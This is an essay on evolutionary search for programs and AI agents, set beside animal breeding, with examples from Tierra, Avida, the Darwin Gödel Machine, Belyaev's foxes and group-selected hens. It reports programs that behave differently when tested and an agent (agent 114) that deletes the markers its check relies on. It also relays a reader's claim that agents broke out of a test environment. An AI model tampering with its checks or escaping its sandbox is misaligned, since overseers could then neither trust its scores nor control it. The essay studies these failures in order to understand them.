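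The computer can also save every generation. A week of the one-minute search, with 100 programs of 10 kilobytes in each generation, takes up about 10 gigabytes, less than many films. If the reviewer finds an unwanted trait on Friday, she can check the generation halfway through the week, then search the first half if the trait is already there and the second half if it isn't. Repeating this finds where the trait began among the 10,080 generations in at most 14 checks, as long as the trait never disappeared after it arose. She can then restore the generation before that, change the test or delete the faulty program, and run the search again from there.

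If the designer has saved the random numbers too, the new run can repeat the old one exactly up to the point where she changed something. If the search uses a company's online language model, she also has to save the model's proposals.

Biologists can restart an evolving population from frozen samples. Barrick Lab reports that contamination forced Lenski's team to do this with two populations, leaving one 2,500 generations behind the others, about a year of transfers, and another 500 behind. Researchers can also thaw bacteria from different generations and grow them together to compare their fitness. The Scientist's *Ever Evolving E. coli* describes how Lenski's team did this with samples from 41 points in the experiment and found no sign of an upper limit to fitness. But thawed bacteria acquire new mutations when they start growing again, so the team can't make a restarted population repeat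 its history.

Designers can therefore keep control of a fast search, but they lose it if they let the search run too long between reviews or fail to recognise a problem when they see it. Rolling back restores only the saved programs, so it can't undo what a program did outside the search or recall copies that someone has already released.

### Whether evaluation is the bottleneck

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who proposed the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios, are more worried about speed. Luc Steels, an AI researcher, said in an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that "the potential speed of AI evolution is deeply alarming." The announcement gives two reasons: AI systems can inherit acquired traits, and they can be improved by design. All three researchers want people to keep absolute, centralised control over how AI systems reproduce.

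One objection is that evaluation, not copying, limits the speed of most searches. A computer can copy a trained network in seconds or minutes, but testing whether a changed copy is better may take hours. Better proposals reduce the number of candidates a search has to try, as they did between FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, but a person or program still has to evaluate each one.

This objection is sound for searches that people run, but it doesn't make those searches safe. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures even when people control the breeding. If a system fails badly once in 100,000 uses, a tester needs about 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. At a minute per trial, this takes 1,000 processors five hours.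 Requiring that test in every generation would slow the one-minute search to about 34 generations a week. A designer could instead use the quick test during the search and run the slow one only on the winner before release, but by then the search might have favoured programs with the fault for thousands of generations.

In an ecosystem scenario, a program that spreads by itself succeeds by leaving copies, so selection doesn't have to wait for anyone to test it. A generation lasts only as long as it takes to make a copy and start it running. Selection would continue while people were still testing variants to work out which were dangerous.

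## The test as the environment that selects

The number of descendants a wild junglefowl leaves depends on whether it finds food, escapes predators, resists disease and attracts a mate, and nobody adds these up into a score. A program in an evolutionary search is usually judged by a single written score in a small world that somebody built, such as a set of tests or a simulated floor. The test affects which programs leave descendants, as the forest does for junglefowl.

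The forest also changes, partly because the other organisms in it are evolving. Living things therefore have to keep adapting, as Stepney (2025) notes in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*. Lehman and colleagues add that one species often creates openings for others, such as parasites and scavengers, and that some traits help only while they are rare.

In the beetle formula, brown beetles always had the same advantage. Suppose instead that a type's advantage shrinks as the type spreads, so that $w = 1.5 - p$, where $p$ is its share of the population. While the type is rare, each member leaves almost 1.5 times as many offspring as each of the others. Once the type makes up half the population, $w$ is 1 and it stops spreading. A fitness function that tests each candidate alone can't have this effect, because a candidate gets the same score whatever the rest of the population is like.

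### Tierra

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, wanted to see what would evolve in a computer without a score. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he complained that most simulations of evolution build in the criteria for success. He thought such artificial selection could never be as creative as natural selection.

Ray's system, Tierra, is a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. He started it with one program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. The program finds its own beginning and end, works out its length, reserves that much memory, copies itself there and starts the copy running. The programs take turns on the processor. When the memory is about 80% full, Tierra starts deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though it deletes those that cause many errors sooner. Tierra also flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions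 copied, so about 3 to 8% of copies of the first program contain a copying error.

Two features of Tierra made parasites possible. First, an instruction to jump to another piece of code uses a short pattern instead of an address, and the computer looks nearby for a matching pattern. Second, a program can run the code in another program's memory, although it can't overwrite that memory.

The first program marks its end with the pattern 1110 and its copying routine with 1100. A single flipped bit in instruction 42 turns the second pattern into another 1110. Ray traced what happens next:

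1. The mutant finds an end mark in the middle of its own code and calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80.
2. It makes an offspring of 45 instructions, which lacks the copying routine.
3. When the offspring tries to copy itself, the computer can't find the routine in the offspring's own code. It searches the surrounding memory and finds the routine in a neighbour.
4. The neighbour's routine copies the short program.

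The parasite doesn't damage its host, but it has 35 fewer instructions to copy and competes with the host for memory. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which took minutes on the larger computers Ray used.

Other programs then evolved in response, so how well a parasite did depended on its neighbours. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted parasites, and some later parasites got past the resistance. "Hyper-parasites" also appeared. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control and replaces the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's. The parasite then spends its processor time copying the hyper-parasite.

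| Neighbours | What happened to parasites |
|---|---|
| None | They could not reproduce |
| The original 80-instruction program | The two types coexisted in a stable cycle |
| A resistant 79-instruction program | They reproduced a little, then disappeared |
| Hyper-parasites | They copied the hyper-parasites and died out |

After the parasites had gone, most programs had close relatives as neighbours. Some programs evolved to reproduce only in groups, by running one another's code, and cheaters soon evolved that exploited these groups. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the first program, while the largest had over 23,000. Ray said he "had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types."

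Ray still had some control over the direction of evolution because he wrote the rule for sharing processor time. Giving every program the same number of steps per turn favours small programs, and he could favour large ones by making the allowance grow faster than a program's length. But he had no comparable setting for parasitism, which followed from rules about patterns and memory that he had written for other reasons.

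### Avida

Avida, a later system, also contains programs that copy themselves, but researchers can reward them for particular behaviour. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how evolution produces abilities that need many parts to work together. Richard Lenski, a biologist, also started the long-running bacteria experiment.

Each population had 3,600 programs on a grid, and every newborn program replaced its parent or a neighbour. The first program had 50 instructions, 15 needed for copying and 35 that did nothing. Copying introduced an average of 0.225 mutations per birth, and a run lasted about 16,000 generations of the original program.

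A program of length $L$ receives processor time in proportion to $L \times M$, where $M$ is a multiplier it can earn. If it has to run $E$ instructions to reproduce, its rate of reproduction is

$$r \propto \frac{L \, M}{E}$$

A program raises $M$ by performing any of nine logical operations on numbers it receives. The two easiest each double $M$. The hardest, EQU, marks every position where two 32-bit strings match, and it multiplies $M$ by 32. The rewards multiply, so a program that performs all nine operations has an $M$ of $2^{25}$, or about 34 million.

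The researchers varied which operations earned a reward.

| Operations rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU had tried more variants, an average of 21.5 million against 12.2 million. But selection did not favor keeping the simpler operations, which supply parts for EQU. Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population mutation by mutation. Its first program to perform EQU needed 35 particular instructions, 22 of which were also necessary for simpler operations. Just before EQU appeared, a mutation had destroyed one of those simpler operations and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU.

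A designer who wanted EQU and rewarded only that would therefore not have got it. To get it, she would have to reward other abilities too, and so select for things she doesn't want for their own sake. She also wouldn't control how her programs performed EQU. The 23 successful populations all did it differently, with between 17 and 43 essential instructions.

Avida is somewhere between natural and artificial selection. People set the list of rewards, which works as a test, but the programs copy themselves, and a program that copies itself more efficiently gains an advantage whether or not anyone wanted it to.

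### Programs that were slow only when tested

Charles Ofria once tried to stop a population of self-copying programs from getting faster, according to a paper he co-wrote with Lehman and colleagues. He was studying how such programs cope with high mutation rates, and faster replication would have confused the results. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

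Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise, because Ofria's attempt to remove fast programs had selected for programs that were fast only outside the test. He found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The system deleted any mutant that replicated faster everywhere, but a mutant that stopped copying itself when it received those inputs passed the test and could then replicate quickly in the main population.

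He then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main population. Programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped them up. A mutant that performs such a task in half its runs has a 50% chance of looking slow in a single test, and so passing. If ten such mutants arise independently, the chance that at least one passes is 99.9%. Testing each mutant ten times would stop nearly all of them, but a mutant that performed the task in only a tenth of its runs would still pass all ten tests about 35% of the time.

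Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates in the main population and deleting any program that replicated faster than its ancestors. This measured the programs where they reproduced, so they could no longer pass by behaving differently elsewhere.

### Fitting the test as it is

Ofria's wishes affected his programs only through the rule that his system applied. In every evolutionary search, candidates likewise adapt to the test as it is, rather than to what its designer meant it to measure, until someone notices the difference and steps in. Lehman and colleagues collected many other examples.

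In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures, made of connected blocks, that were supposed to walk. Their fitness was their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, because falling moved them over the ground quickly. Sims solved this by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

A researcher named Krcah had more trouble evolving creatures that could jump. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall, motionless towers. So he changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times better than before. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and as they toppled head first, the foot of the pole swung up into the air. Both scores were sensible measures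 of jumping for creatures of ordinary shape, but the search could produce other shapes too.

In another case the score was reasonable but the simulation was faulty. In 1997 Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake an aircraft landing on a carrier while putting as little stress as possible on the aircraft and pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress. The same settings would have put an enormous force on a real aircraft.

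Sometimes the flaw in a test is the order of its items. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted neural networks to learn by experience which objects were safe to eat. They changed the poisonous objects in every generation, so that networks couldn't evolve with the answers built in. But they always alternated food and poison. The networks that evolved ignored most of their sensory input and alternated between eating and not eating. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

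GenProg, the program-repair system that returned an empty list instead of a sorted one, also produced a program that changed the test. In that experiment, each program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct answers, which were in files on the same computer. One program deleted the files. With no answers to compare, the test gave full marks to every program in the population. For a while, the score did not affect which programs the computer copied.

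Adrian Thompson's experiment had no such mistake. He evolved the connections on a real chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations the circuit did so perfectly. But it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on quirks of that chip. It got worse when he switched off parts that weren't connected to the main circuit. Thompson had tested every candidate on one chip in one room, so nothing in the test favoured circuits that would work anywhere else.

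These stories can't show how often such things happen, because the authors picked the best of 90 submissions. They say that a gap between the intended and the actual criterion is probably the most common surprise in their field. Most of the researchers fixed the problem once they saw it, but in one project, physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon got a result with all the atoms at the same point in space. They corrected their model, got another impossible result and gave up on the collaboration.

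The collection may also make such flaws seem easier to notice than they are. Feldt became suspicious because his results were too good, and a video showed what Krcah's creatures were doing. A flaw that produced believable results might never have become an anecdote. One evolved player of the Atari game *Q\*bert* raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million by using a bug that the game's original developers hadn't known about.

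### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The candidates in these experiments were fairly simple, and most of the changes were random. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a capable AI system writes the changes to its own code. The name comes from the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody found a workable way to build one until capable language models arrived. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test.

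Their system evolves coding agents. A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The model itself, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, never changes. What evolves is the code around it, including its tools and the steps it follows. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The loop has five steps:

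1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents. The odds are better for agents with high scores and worse for those that already have many working offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. Have the parent study the records of its own test and propose a new feature.
3. Have the parent add that feature to its own code, which makes a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. The best agents get a further 140.
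5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

The tasks came from two collections. SWE-bench consists of problems in existing Python projects, and solving one may require changing several files. Polyglot covers several programming languages, and most of its tasks involve writing a solution in a single file. The researchers ran 80 rounds of the loop on each collection, and the run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. They also tested the best agents on the other collection and with other language models.

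| Test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. Much less of the Polyglot agent's improvement carried over to SWE-bench. The agents had evidently become better at programming in general, but they had also adapted to the kind of task in their own test.

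A human programmer might have made some of the changes. Agents became able to view part of a file and to replace a single piece of text. They also began to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. The winner's line of descent twice passed through an agent that scored worse than its parent, much as the line to EQU had in Avida.

Zhang and colleagues tested two altered versions of the system. In one, the first agent wrote all the changes, and progress soon levelled off. The other kept only the latest working agent, so one bad change made later improvements harder. They conclude that the system needs both self-modification and an archive.

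They also assume that an agent that scores better on programming tasks will be better at improving itself, since improving itself is a programming task. In ageing evolution, the high scorers passed on their designs but had no influence on how their offspring would differ. Here, the high scorers help determine those differences, so a flaw in the test can affect how new variants are produced as well as which ones are selected.

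### Agent 114

Zhang and colleagues found such a flaw in a smaller experiment with a different goal. When its input was very long, the language model sometimes wrote out a command and a plausible result without running anything. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had not run them. The researchers ran the loop for 150 rounds to see whether it would produce a fix.

To detect these inventions, they had the agent's code insert markers into the record whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. Each agent attempted three tasks. On each, it could score up to 1 for avoiding imitation and, if it did, up to 2 for also using a tool every time the system called the model.

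Agent 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use, and it tried remedies such as removing claims about tools that the model hadn't used. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2, after only two changes in its line of descent. It had deleted the code that inserted the markers, although it was told not to change them. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the check found no imitation, but the original problem remained.

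The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents while the agents modified themselves, and report that such exploits were more common when the code was visible. Hiding it wasn't enough, because the check relied on markers in code that the agents could edit. Other things being equal, the loop would have favored agent 114 over agent 96 as a parent. The archive records every change, so a person could read the code and see that agent 96 was actually better.

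The obvious remedy is to prevent the candidates from changing anything the score depends on. In this experiment, that would have meant recording tool use with a separate program. It would not have helped Krcah, whose creatures never altered his measurements. A designer has to protect the test from the candidates and, separately, make sure it measures the right thing.

### Breeding or open evolution

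Müller, Steels and Szathmáry class Tierra as an ecosystem scenario and see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards one. They emphasise that the Darwin Gödel Machine's open-ended exploration improves both its scores and its ability to write code, and therefore to change itself.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that people chose the SWE-bench and Polyglot benchmarks, and that success on them largely determines which agents have offspring. None of the agents reproduces on its own outside the experiment. He therefore considers the Darwin Gödel Machine a breeding programme, and quotes the AI system Claude, which compares it to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria exposed to an antibiotic.

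Boudry is right that designers set the selection pressure. When the researchers wanted less imitation instead of better programming, they replaced the score, and the same loop began to favour different agents. They also set the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agents couldn't edit those rules. Ray had far less control over what succeeded in Tierra.

But Müller, Steels and Szathmáry raise another objection, which Boudry also discusses. Farmers select animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animals. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may affect control. Boudry answers that people have selected chess programs for ability for decades and find them no harder to control. This is a good reply to the claim that ability brings a wish to dominate, but it is less convincing about control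 over the test, since a chess program can't edit the rules of chess or the record of who won. Agent 114 did edit something its score depended on, and it did so using its ability to change its own code.

Later systems leave less of the procedure fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can then be a valuable parent if its descendants improve. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task instead of between tests. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Hyperagents goes further by letting agents edit the procedure that produces the modifications.

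People can still control the score in a system with any of these features, just as a breeder could let the hens choose their own mates and still decide which chicks to keep. The process would become less like breeding and more like an ecosystem if the agents could also change the score, or copy themselves without needing one.

### Tests that evolve too

A search has plenty of time to find the flaws in a fixed test. One way to avoid this is to let the test evolve too. In coevolution, two or more populations adapt to one another, as hosts and parasites did in Tierra.

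The computer scientist Danny Hillis used coevolution to design sorting networks in 1990. A sorting network is a fixed series of steps, each of which compares two numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Hillis wanted a network that could sort any 16 numbers in as few steps as possible. Without coevolution, his best network needed 65 steps. He then evolved a population of lists alongside the networks and scored each list by how badly the networks sorted it. As the networks improved, lists that exposed their remaining faults became more common. The best network then needed 61 steps, one more than the best that people had designed.

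Under coevolution, the actual criterion can still differ from the intended one. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 class at the University of Texas in which students' programs competed at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. The criterion was winning, and one evolved player won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their records of the board to include that move, ran out of memory and crashed.

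Other candidates can also add selection pressures that nobody specified. Mitri and colleagues rewarded small robots for finding food and avoiding poison, and gave each robot a blue light. In some experiments, robots came to treat blue as a sign of food, and competing robots then switched on their lights next to poison. In other experiments, robots that had found food drove behind the food, which hid their lights. The researchers never scored honesty or concealment. These behaviours raised a robot's score only because of how the other robots reacted.

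A score against coevolving opponents is also hard to interpret. A player that wins half its games against this week's opponents may be much stronger than one that won half its games last week, or both populations may have returned to earlier strategies. A designer can check by keeping a set of old opponents and testing new players against them.

POET, which researchers at Uber AI Labs introduced in 2019, generates whole environments. It started with a simulated two-legged walker on a flat course. At intervals it altered courses by adding or changing stumps, gaps and rough ground. It kept a new course only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and gave priority to courses unlike those it already had. Each course had its own walker, and POET regularly tested whether a walker from another course did better there.

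These transfers improved one walker that had learned to shuffle along flat ground without standing up properly. A copy of it moved to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. Its descendant then returned to the flat course and walked faster than the original. POET also produced walkers for difficult courses on which the same learning method failed when it started from scratch. The easier courses had prepared these walkers for the difficult ones, as the smaller rewards did for candidates in Avida.

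The designers of POET chose which kinds of obstacle could appear, how to score a walker and what counted as too easy or too hard, but they didn't choose the particular courses. Zhang and colleagues suggest evolving the tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine together with its agents, so that a single fixed objective no longer limits them. If a language model wrote those tasks, its tendencies would influence what the agents adapted to, as they already influence the variants when a model generates them.

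A rule that keeps only tasks of moderate difficulty could also discard the tasks a designer most needs. Suppose every agent gets full marks on a simple task, but some do so by editing the record of the result. The system would discard the task as too easy, even though anyone who read the agents' code for it would have discovered the tampering.

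## How selecting one trait changes others

Even selection with a flawless test can produce traits that no designer chose. Parents pass on whole genomes or whole programs, so selecting one trait also changes others that tend to occur with it.

### Sober's sieve

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober describes a toy that sorts balls. It is a closed tube with several floors, and the holes in each floor are smaller than those in the floor above. The balls come in several sizes, each with its own colour, and the smallest are green. When a child shakes the tube, only the green balls reach the bottom.

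Sober distinguishes selection *for* a property from selection *of* objects. His example is a toy in which balls fall through holes if they are small enough, and all the small balls are green. The toy selects for small size, because size determines whether a ball falls through. It therefore selects both small balls and green balls, since they are the same balls. Colour has no effect on the outcome, so a small ball painted red would still fall.

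People who write a test decide what it selects for, but the result also depends on which traits occur together in the population. When balls are sifted through holes, for example, someone who examined only the holes could predict the size of the balls at the bottom but not their colour.

### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation for the change in the average of any trait. Suppose individual $i$ has trait value $z_i$ and leaves $w_i$ descendants, and the averages are $\bar z$ and $\bar w$. Then

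$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The covariance in the first term measures how much the trait and the number of descendants vary together. In the second term, $\Delta z$ is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring, with more weight given to parents with more offspring. The average trait changes because individuals with more of the trait leave more or fewer descendants, and because offspring differ from their parents.

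Suppose four programs contain 3, 2, 2 and 1 safety checks, an average of 2. The test measures only speed, and each check slows a program down, so the program with three checks leaves no copies, the two with two checks leave one each, and the one with one check leaves two. If the copies are exact, the next generation has 2, 2, 1 and 1 checks, and the average falls by 0.5, which makes the first term −0.5. If a language model rewrites the copies and adds a check to one in five on average, the second term is 0.2 and the average falls by only 0.3.

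The equation applies to safety checks as much as to speed, even though nobody put safety checks in the fitness function. It doesn't distinguish traits that cause success from traits that merely accompany it, so it describes selection of a trait, whether or not there was selection for it. The covariance between a trait and success can even arise by chance, as when someone happens to step on the green beetles.

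### The breeder's equation

A breeder wants to know in advance how much a trait will change. The breeder's equation gives a forecast:

$$R = h^2 S$$

Here $S$ is the difference between the selected parents' average and their generation's average, and $R$ is the resulting difference between the next generation's average and that same generation's average. The heritability $h^2$ is the share of a trait's variation that comes from inherited differences that offspring reliably share with their parents. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, write the same forecast as the product of selection intensity, accuracy and the genetic standard deviation. Intensity is how far the selected parents exceed the average, in standard deviations. Accuracy is how well the breeder's measurement tracks the animal's genetic merit.

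If a farmer keeps only the fifth of her cows that give the most milk, the selection intensity is 1.4 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.49, milk yield rises by $1.4 \times 0.49 = 0.69$ standard deviations per generation.

Now suppose that docility has the same heritability, and that the genetic correlation between docility and milk is −0.3. This means that genes which raise one tend, rather weakly, to lower the other. Selection on trait $X$ changes trait $Y$ by

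$$CR_Y = i\, h_X h_Y\, r\, \sigma_Y$$

where $i$ is the intensity, $r$ the genetic correlation and $\sigma_Y$ the standard deviation of $Y$. Geneticists call this a correlated response. For the cows it is $1.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \times (-0.3) = -0.21$, so docility falls by about a fifth of a standard deviation per generation. A farmer might not notice that in one generation. After ten, if the figures stayed constant, the average cow would be less docile than 98% of the original herd.

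The farmer can prevent this by selecting on both traits. Write $\beta_X$ and $\beta_Y$ for the selection gradients, which measure how strongly an animal's chance of breeding depends on each trait when the other stays the same. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta X \\ \Delta Y \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.49 & -0.147 \\ -0.147 & 0.49 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \beta_X \\ \beta_Y \end{pmatrix}$$

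The genetic covariance is −0.147, or $-0.3 \times 0.49$. Docility stays constant when $\beta_Y = 0.3\,\beta_X$. Milk yield then rises by $0.446\,\beta_X$ instead of $0.49\,\beta_X$, a 9% smaller gain. To do this, the farmer would rank her cows by milk yield plus 0.3 times docility. If non-inherited influences such as feed affect the two traits independently, she can still keep a fifth of the herd and increase milk yield by about 0.62 per generation.

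The share of progress lost is the square of the correlation, so it would be 49% at a correlation of −0.7. At −1, the farmer could not raise milk yield without losing docility.

Two traits can be correlated because one gene affects both, or because their genes lie close together on a chromosome, so offspring usually inherit them together. Recombination eventually separates neighbouring genes but can't separate two effects of one gene. In a search where each program has a single parent, offspring inherit all of the parent's code together, so a behaviour unrelated to the score can spread because the winning program happened to have it. Designers can detect such accidents by running the search several times, since the same accident is unlikely to happen in every run. But if the same code produces both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour, the two will keep appearing together.

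### Belyaev's foxes

The best-known experiment on correlated responses began in the Soviet Union in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (Gleeson and Wilson, 2023) describes how researchers put a gloved hand into each cage and recorded how fearful or aggressive the fox was. They used the results to breed a tame line, an aggressive line and a control line. According to *Human Social Evolution*, about 10% of the foxes in each generation were chosen for the tame line.

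Within a few generations, the tamest foxes sought out people without fear. They also had shorter jaws, drooping ears, patches of white fur, weaker stress responses and a changed breeding season, although nobody had selected for these traits. Many domestic animals share some of them, and biologists call the pattern the domestication syndrome. One popular explanation is that selection for tameness alters neural crest cells, which move through the embryo and help form the adrenal glands, the jaw and the pigment cells. Altering these cells could change the other features too.

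*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada. The founders came from stock bred in captivity for about 50 years, and some already had traits that others later attributed to Belyaev's selection. "They were actually preexisting in the population," co-author Elinor Karlsson told Science News, in *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*. The experiment also began with a small number of unusually friendly foxes, so some traits may have become common by chance. Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the start, disputes Karlsson's argument.

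Skull measurements partly support the critics. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found a larger difference between wild and farmed foxes than between unselected and tame farmed foxes. The unselected foxes fell between the other two groups on the main measure of shape, so some change may also have accompanied selection for tameness. The samples were small.

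Lord and colleagues also doubt that the domestication syndrome exists, because they found no species that met their criteria. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* argues that their criteria are too restrictive and exclude changes that nearly all domestic animals share. Gleeson and Wilson accept the syndrome but reject the usual explanation. They argue that captivity changes several selection pressures at once. For example, males no longer compete for mates in the same way, and females have different food, fewer predators and more stress during pregnancy. Similar pressures could produce similar traits in different species without any genetic link to tameness.

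In Sober's terms, the dispute is about whether short jaws came along with selection for tameness or whether something else about captivity selected for them. A breeder who wanted to avoid short jaws would change the selection criterion in the first case and the conditions of captivity in the second. The tame and aggressive lines are still good evidence that people can select for a disposition if they measure it directly.

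### Laying hens in shared cages

To get more eggs, breeders can house each hen alone, count her eggs and breed from the best layers. This causes trouble when farmers house the hens together, because hens peck one another, sometimes to death, and a hen's egg count in a single cage doesn't measure how she treats others.

*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) reviews an experiment in which William Muir selected hens by family rather than individually. He housed hens from a commercial line in family groups and bred from the groups with the best results. He left their beaks untrimmed, although farmers often trim them to limit injuries. In five generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, and eggs per hen housed, a measure that includes hens that died, rose from 91 to 237.

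About 20 years after taking the first sample, the researchers took another from the same commercial line. Its breeders had kept selecting hens for their output in single cages. The researchers compared the second sample with the group-selected line and with a control line bred at random from the original stock.

| Line | How people chose the parents | Deaths by 58 weeks in 12-bird cages |
|---|---|---|
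| Commercial | By output in single cages | 89% |
| Control | At random | 54% |
| Group-selected | By the results of family groups | 20% |

The commercial hens laid the most eggs in single cages, but the group-selected hens laid the most in shared cages. The commercial breeders had succeeded by their own measure, but had also made the birds much worse at living together. Bright light and untrimmed beaks made the effect larger than it would be on most farms, where dim light and beak trimming reduce pecking.

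Ellen and colleagues explain such results by dividing a hen's genetic influence into her effect on herself, $A_D$, and her effect on each cage mate, $A_S$. In a cage of $n$ hens, her total effect is

$$A_D + (n-1)A_S$$

Suppose a gene makes a hen lay 10 more eggs but makes each of her 11 cage mates lay 2 fewer. In a mixed cage, she lays more than the others, so a breeder who compares individuals picks her. Her total effect on the cage is $10 - 22 = -12$ eggs. Once every hen has the gene, each lays 12 fewer than before. A family in which all the hens carry the gene lays fewer eggs as a group, so a breeder who compares families rejects it.

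The effect also appears in other species. Ellen and colleagues cite an experiment with flour beetles in which individual selection for a larger population produced a smaller one. In Muir's work on quail, selection for body weight produced almost no response when he assigned birds to cages at random. When he housed half-siblings together, the response was about ten times as large, and deaths fell from 8.5% to 6.6%.

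Breeders can also select against pecking directly, and one experiment reduced it significantly in three generations. But someone has to watch the birds, which takes too long for a commercial programme. Selecting against pecking also acts only on the attacker's genes, while whether a hen dies of cannibalism depends partly on her own.

Group selection works best when groups are small, consist of close relatives, rarely exchange members and leave no survivors if they fail. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* notes that these conditions seem rare in nature, which is why most biologists doubt that group selection explains much cooperation there. A breeder can impose these conditions, though breeding from whole families increases inbreeding.

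Software designers can go further by filling a group with exact copies of one program. According to Ellen and colleagues' formula, individual selection always moves the trait in the intended direction when the members of a group are clones. A program that takes more than its share of memory may score well alone, but twelve copies on one machine would take memory from one another. Selecting among clones protects only the members of the group, because nothing in the score would discourage the copies from cooperating at the expense of other programs or people.

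### Ability and controllability

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider systems whose components and learning rules can evolve. They object that selecting farm animals for milk or fur colour left people in control, but selecting AI for cognitive ability may not. This is a prediction of a correlated response, in which selecting for one trait, cognitive ability, also changes another, how easily people can control the system.

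This comparison oversimplifies farm breeding. Gleeson and Wilson describe tameness as the most consistent change in domestic animals, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research acknowledges in its announcement of the paper that breeding has made them easier to control. Farmers therefore benefited from some selection for docility. Muir's hens also show that selecting for a trait that looks harmless, such as egg production, can produce dangerous behaviour.

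Boudry thinks a wish to dominate has to come from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection. His example of chess programs shows that, for some abilities, the correlation between skill and a wish to dominate can be close to zero. A coding agent's skill is more general, because the ability it uses to repair a program also lets it tamper with a test, as agent 114 did.

Boudry also argues that companies, customers and regulators all want obedient systems, so developers select for docility as well as ability. In the cow example, docility rises despite the negative correlation whenever its selection gradient is more than 0.3 times that for milk. Müller and his co-authors could therefore be right about the correlation while Boudry is right about the outcome. Boudry quotes Will Rinehart's observation that models have scored better on alignment tests over time. That trend combines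 the effects of selecting for ability and for good behaviour, so it can't show whether the correlation is positive or negative.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues refer to a "trade-off between utility and controllability" but don't measure it. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, denies that today's models have goals of their own. A reader commenting on that essay objects that OpenAI's agents recently broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which the reader describes as extreme competence at following a path, without malice. One incident can't establish a correlation, but this one does show why the chess example is not enough, since loss of control may not require a wish to dominate.

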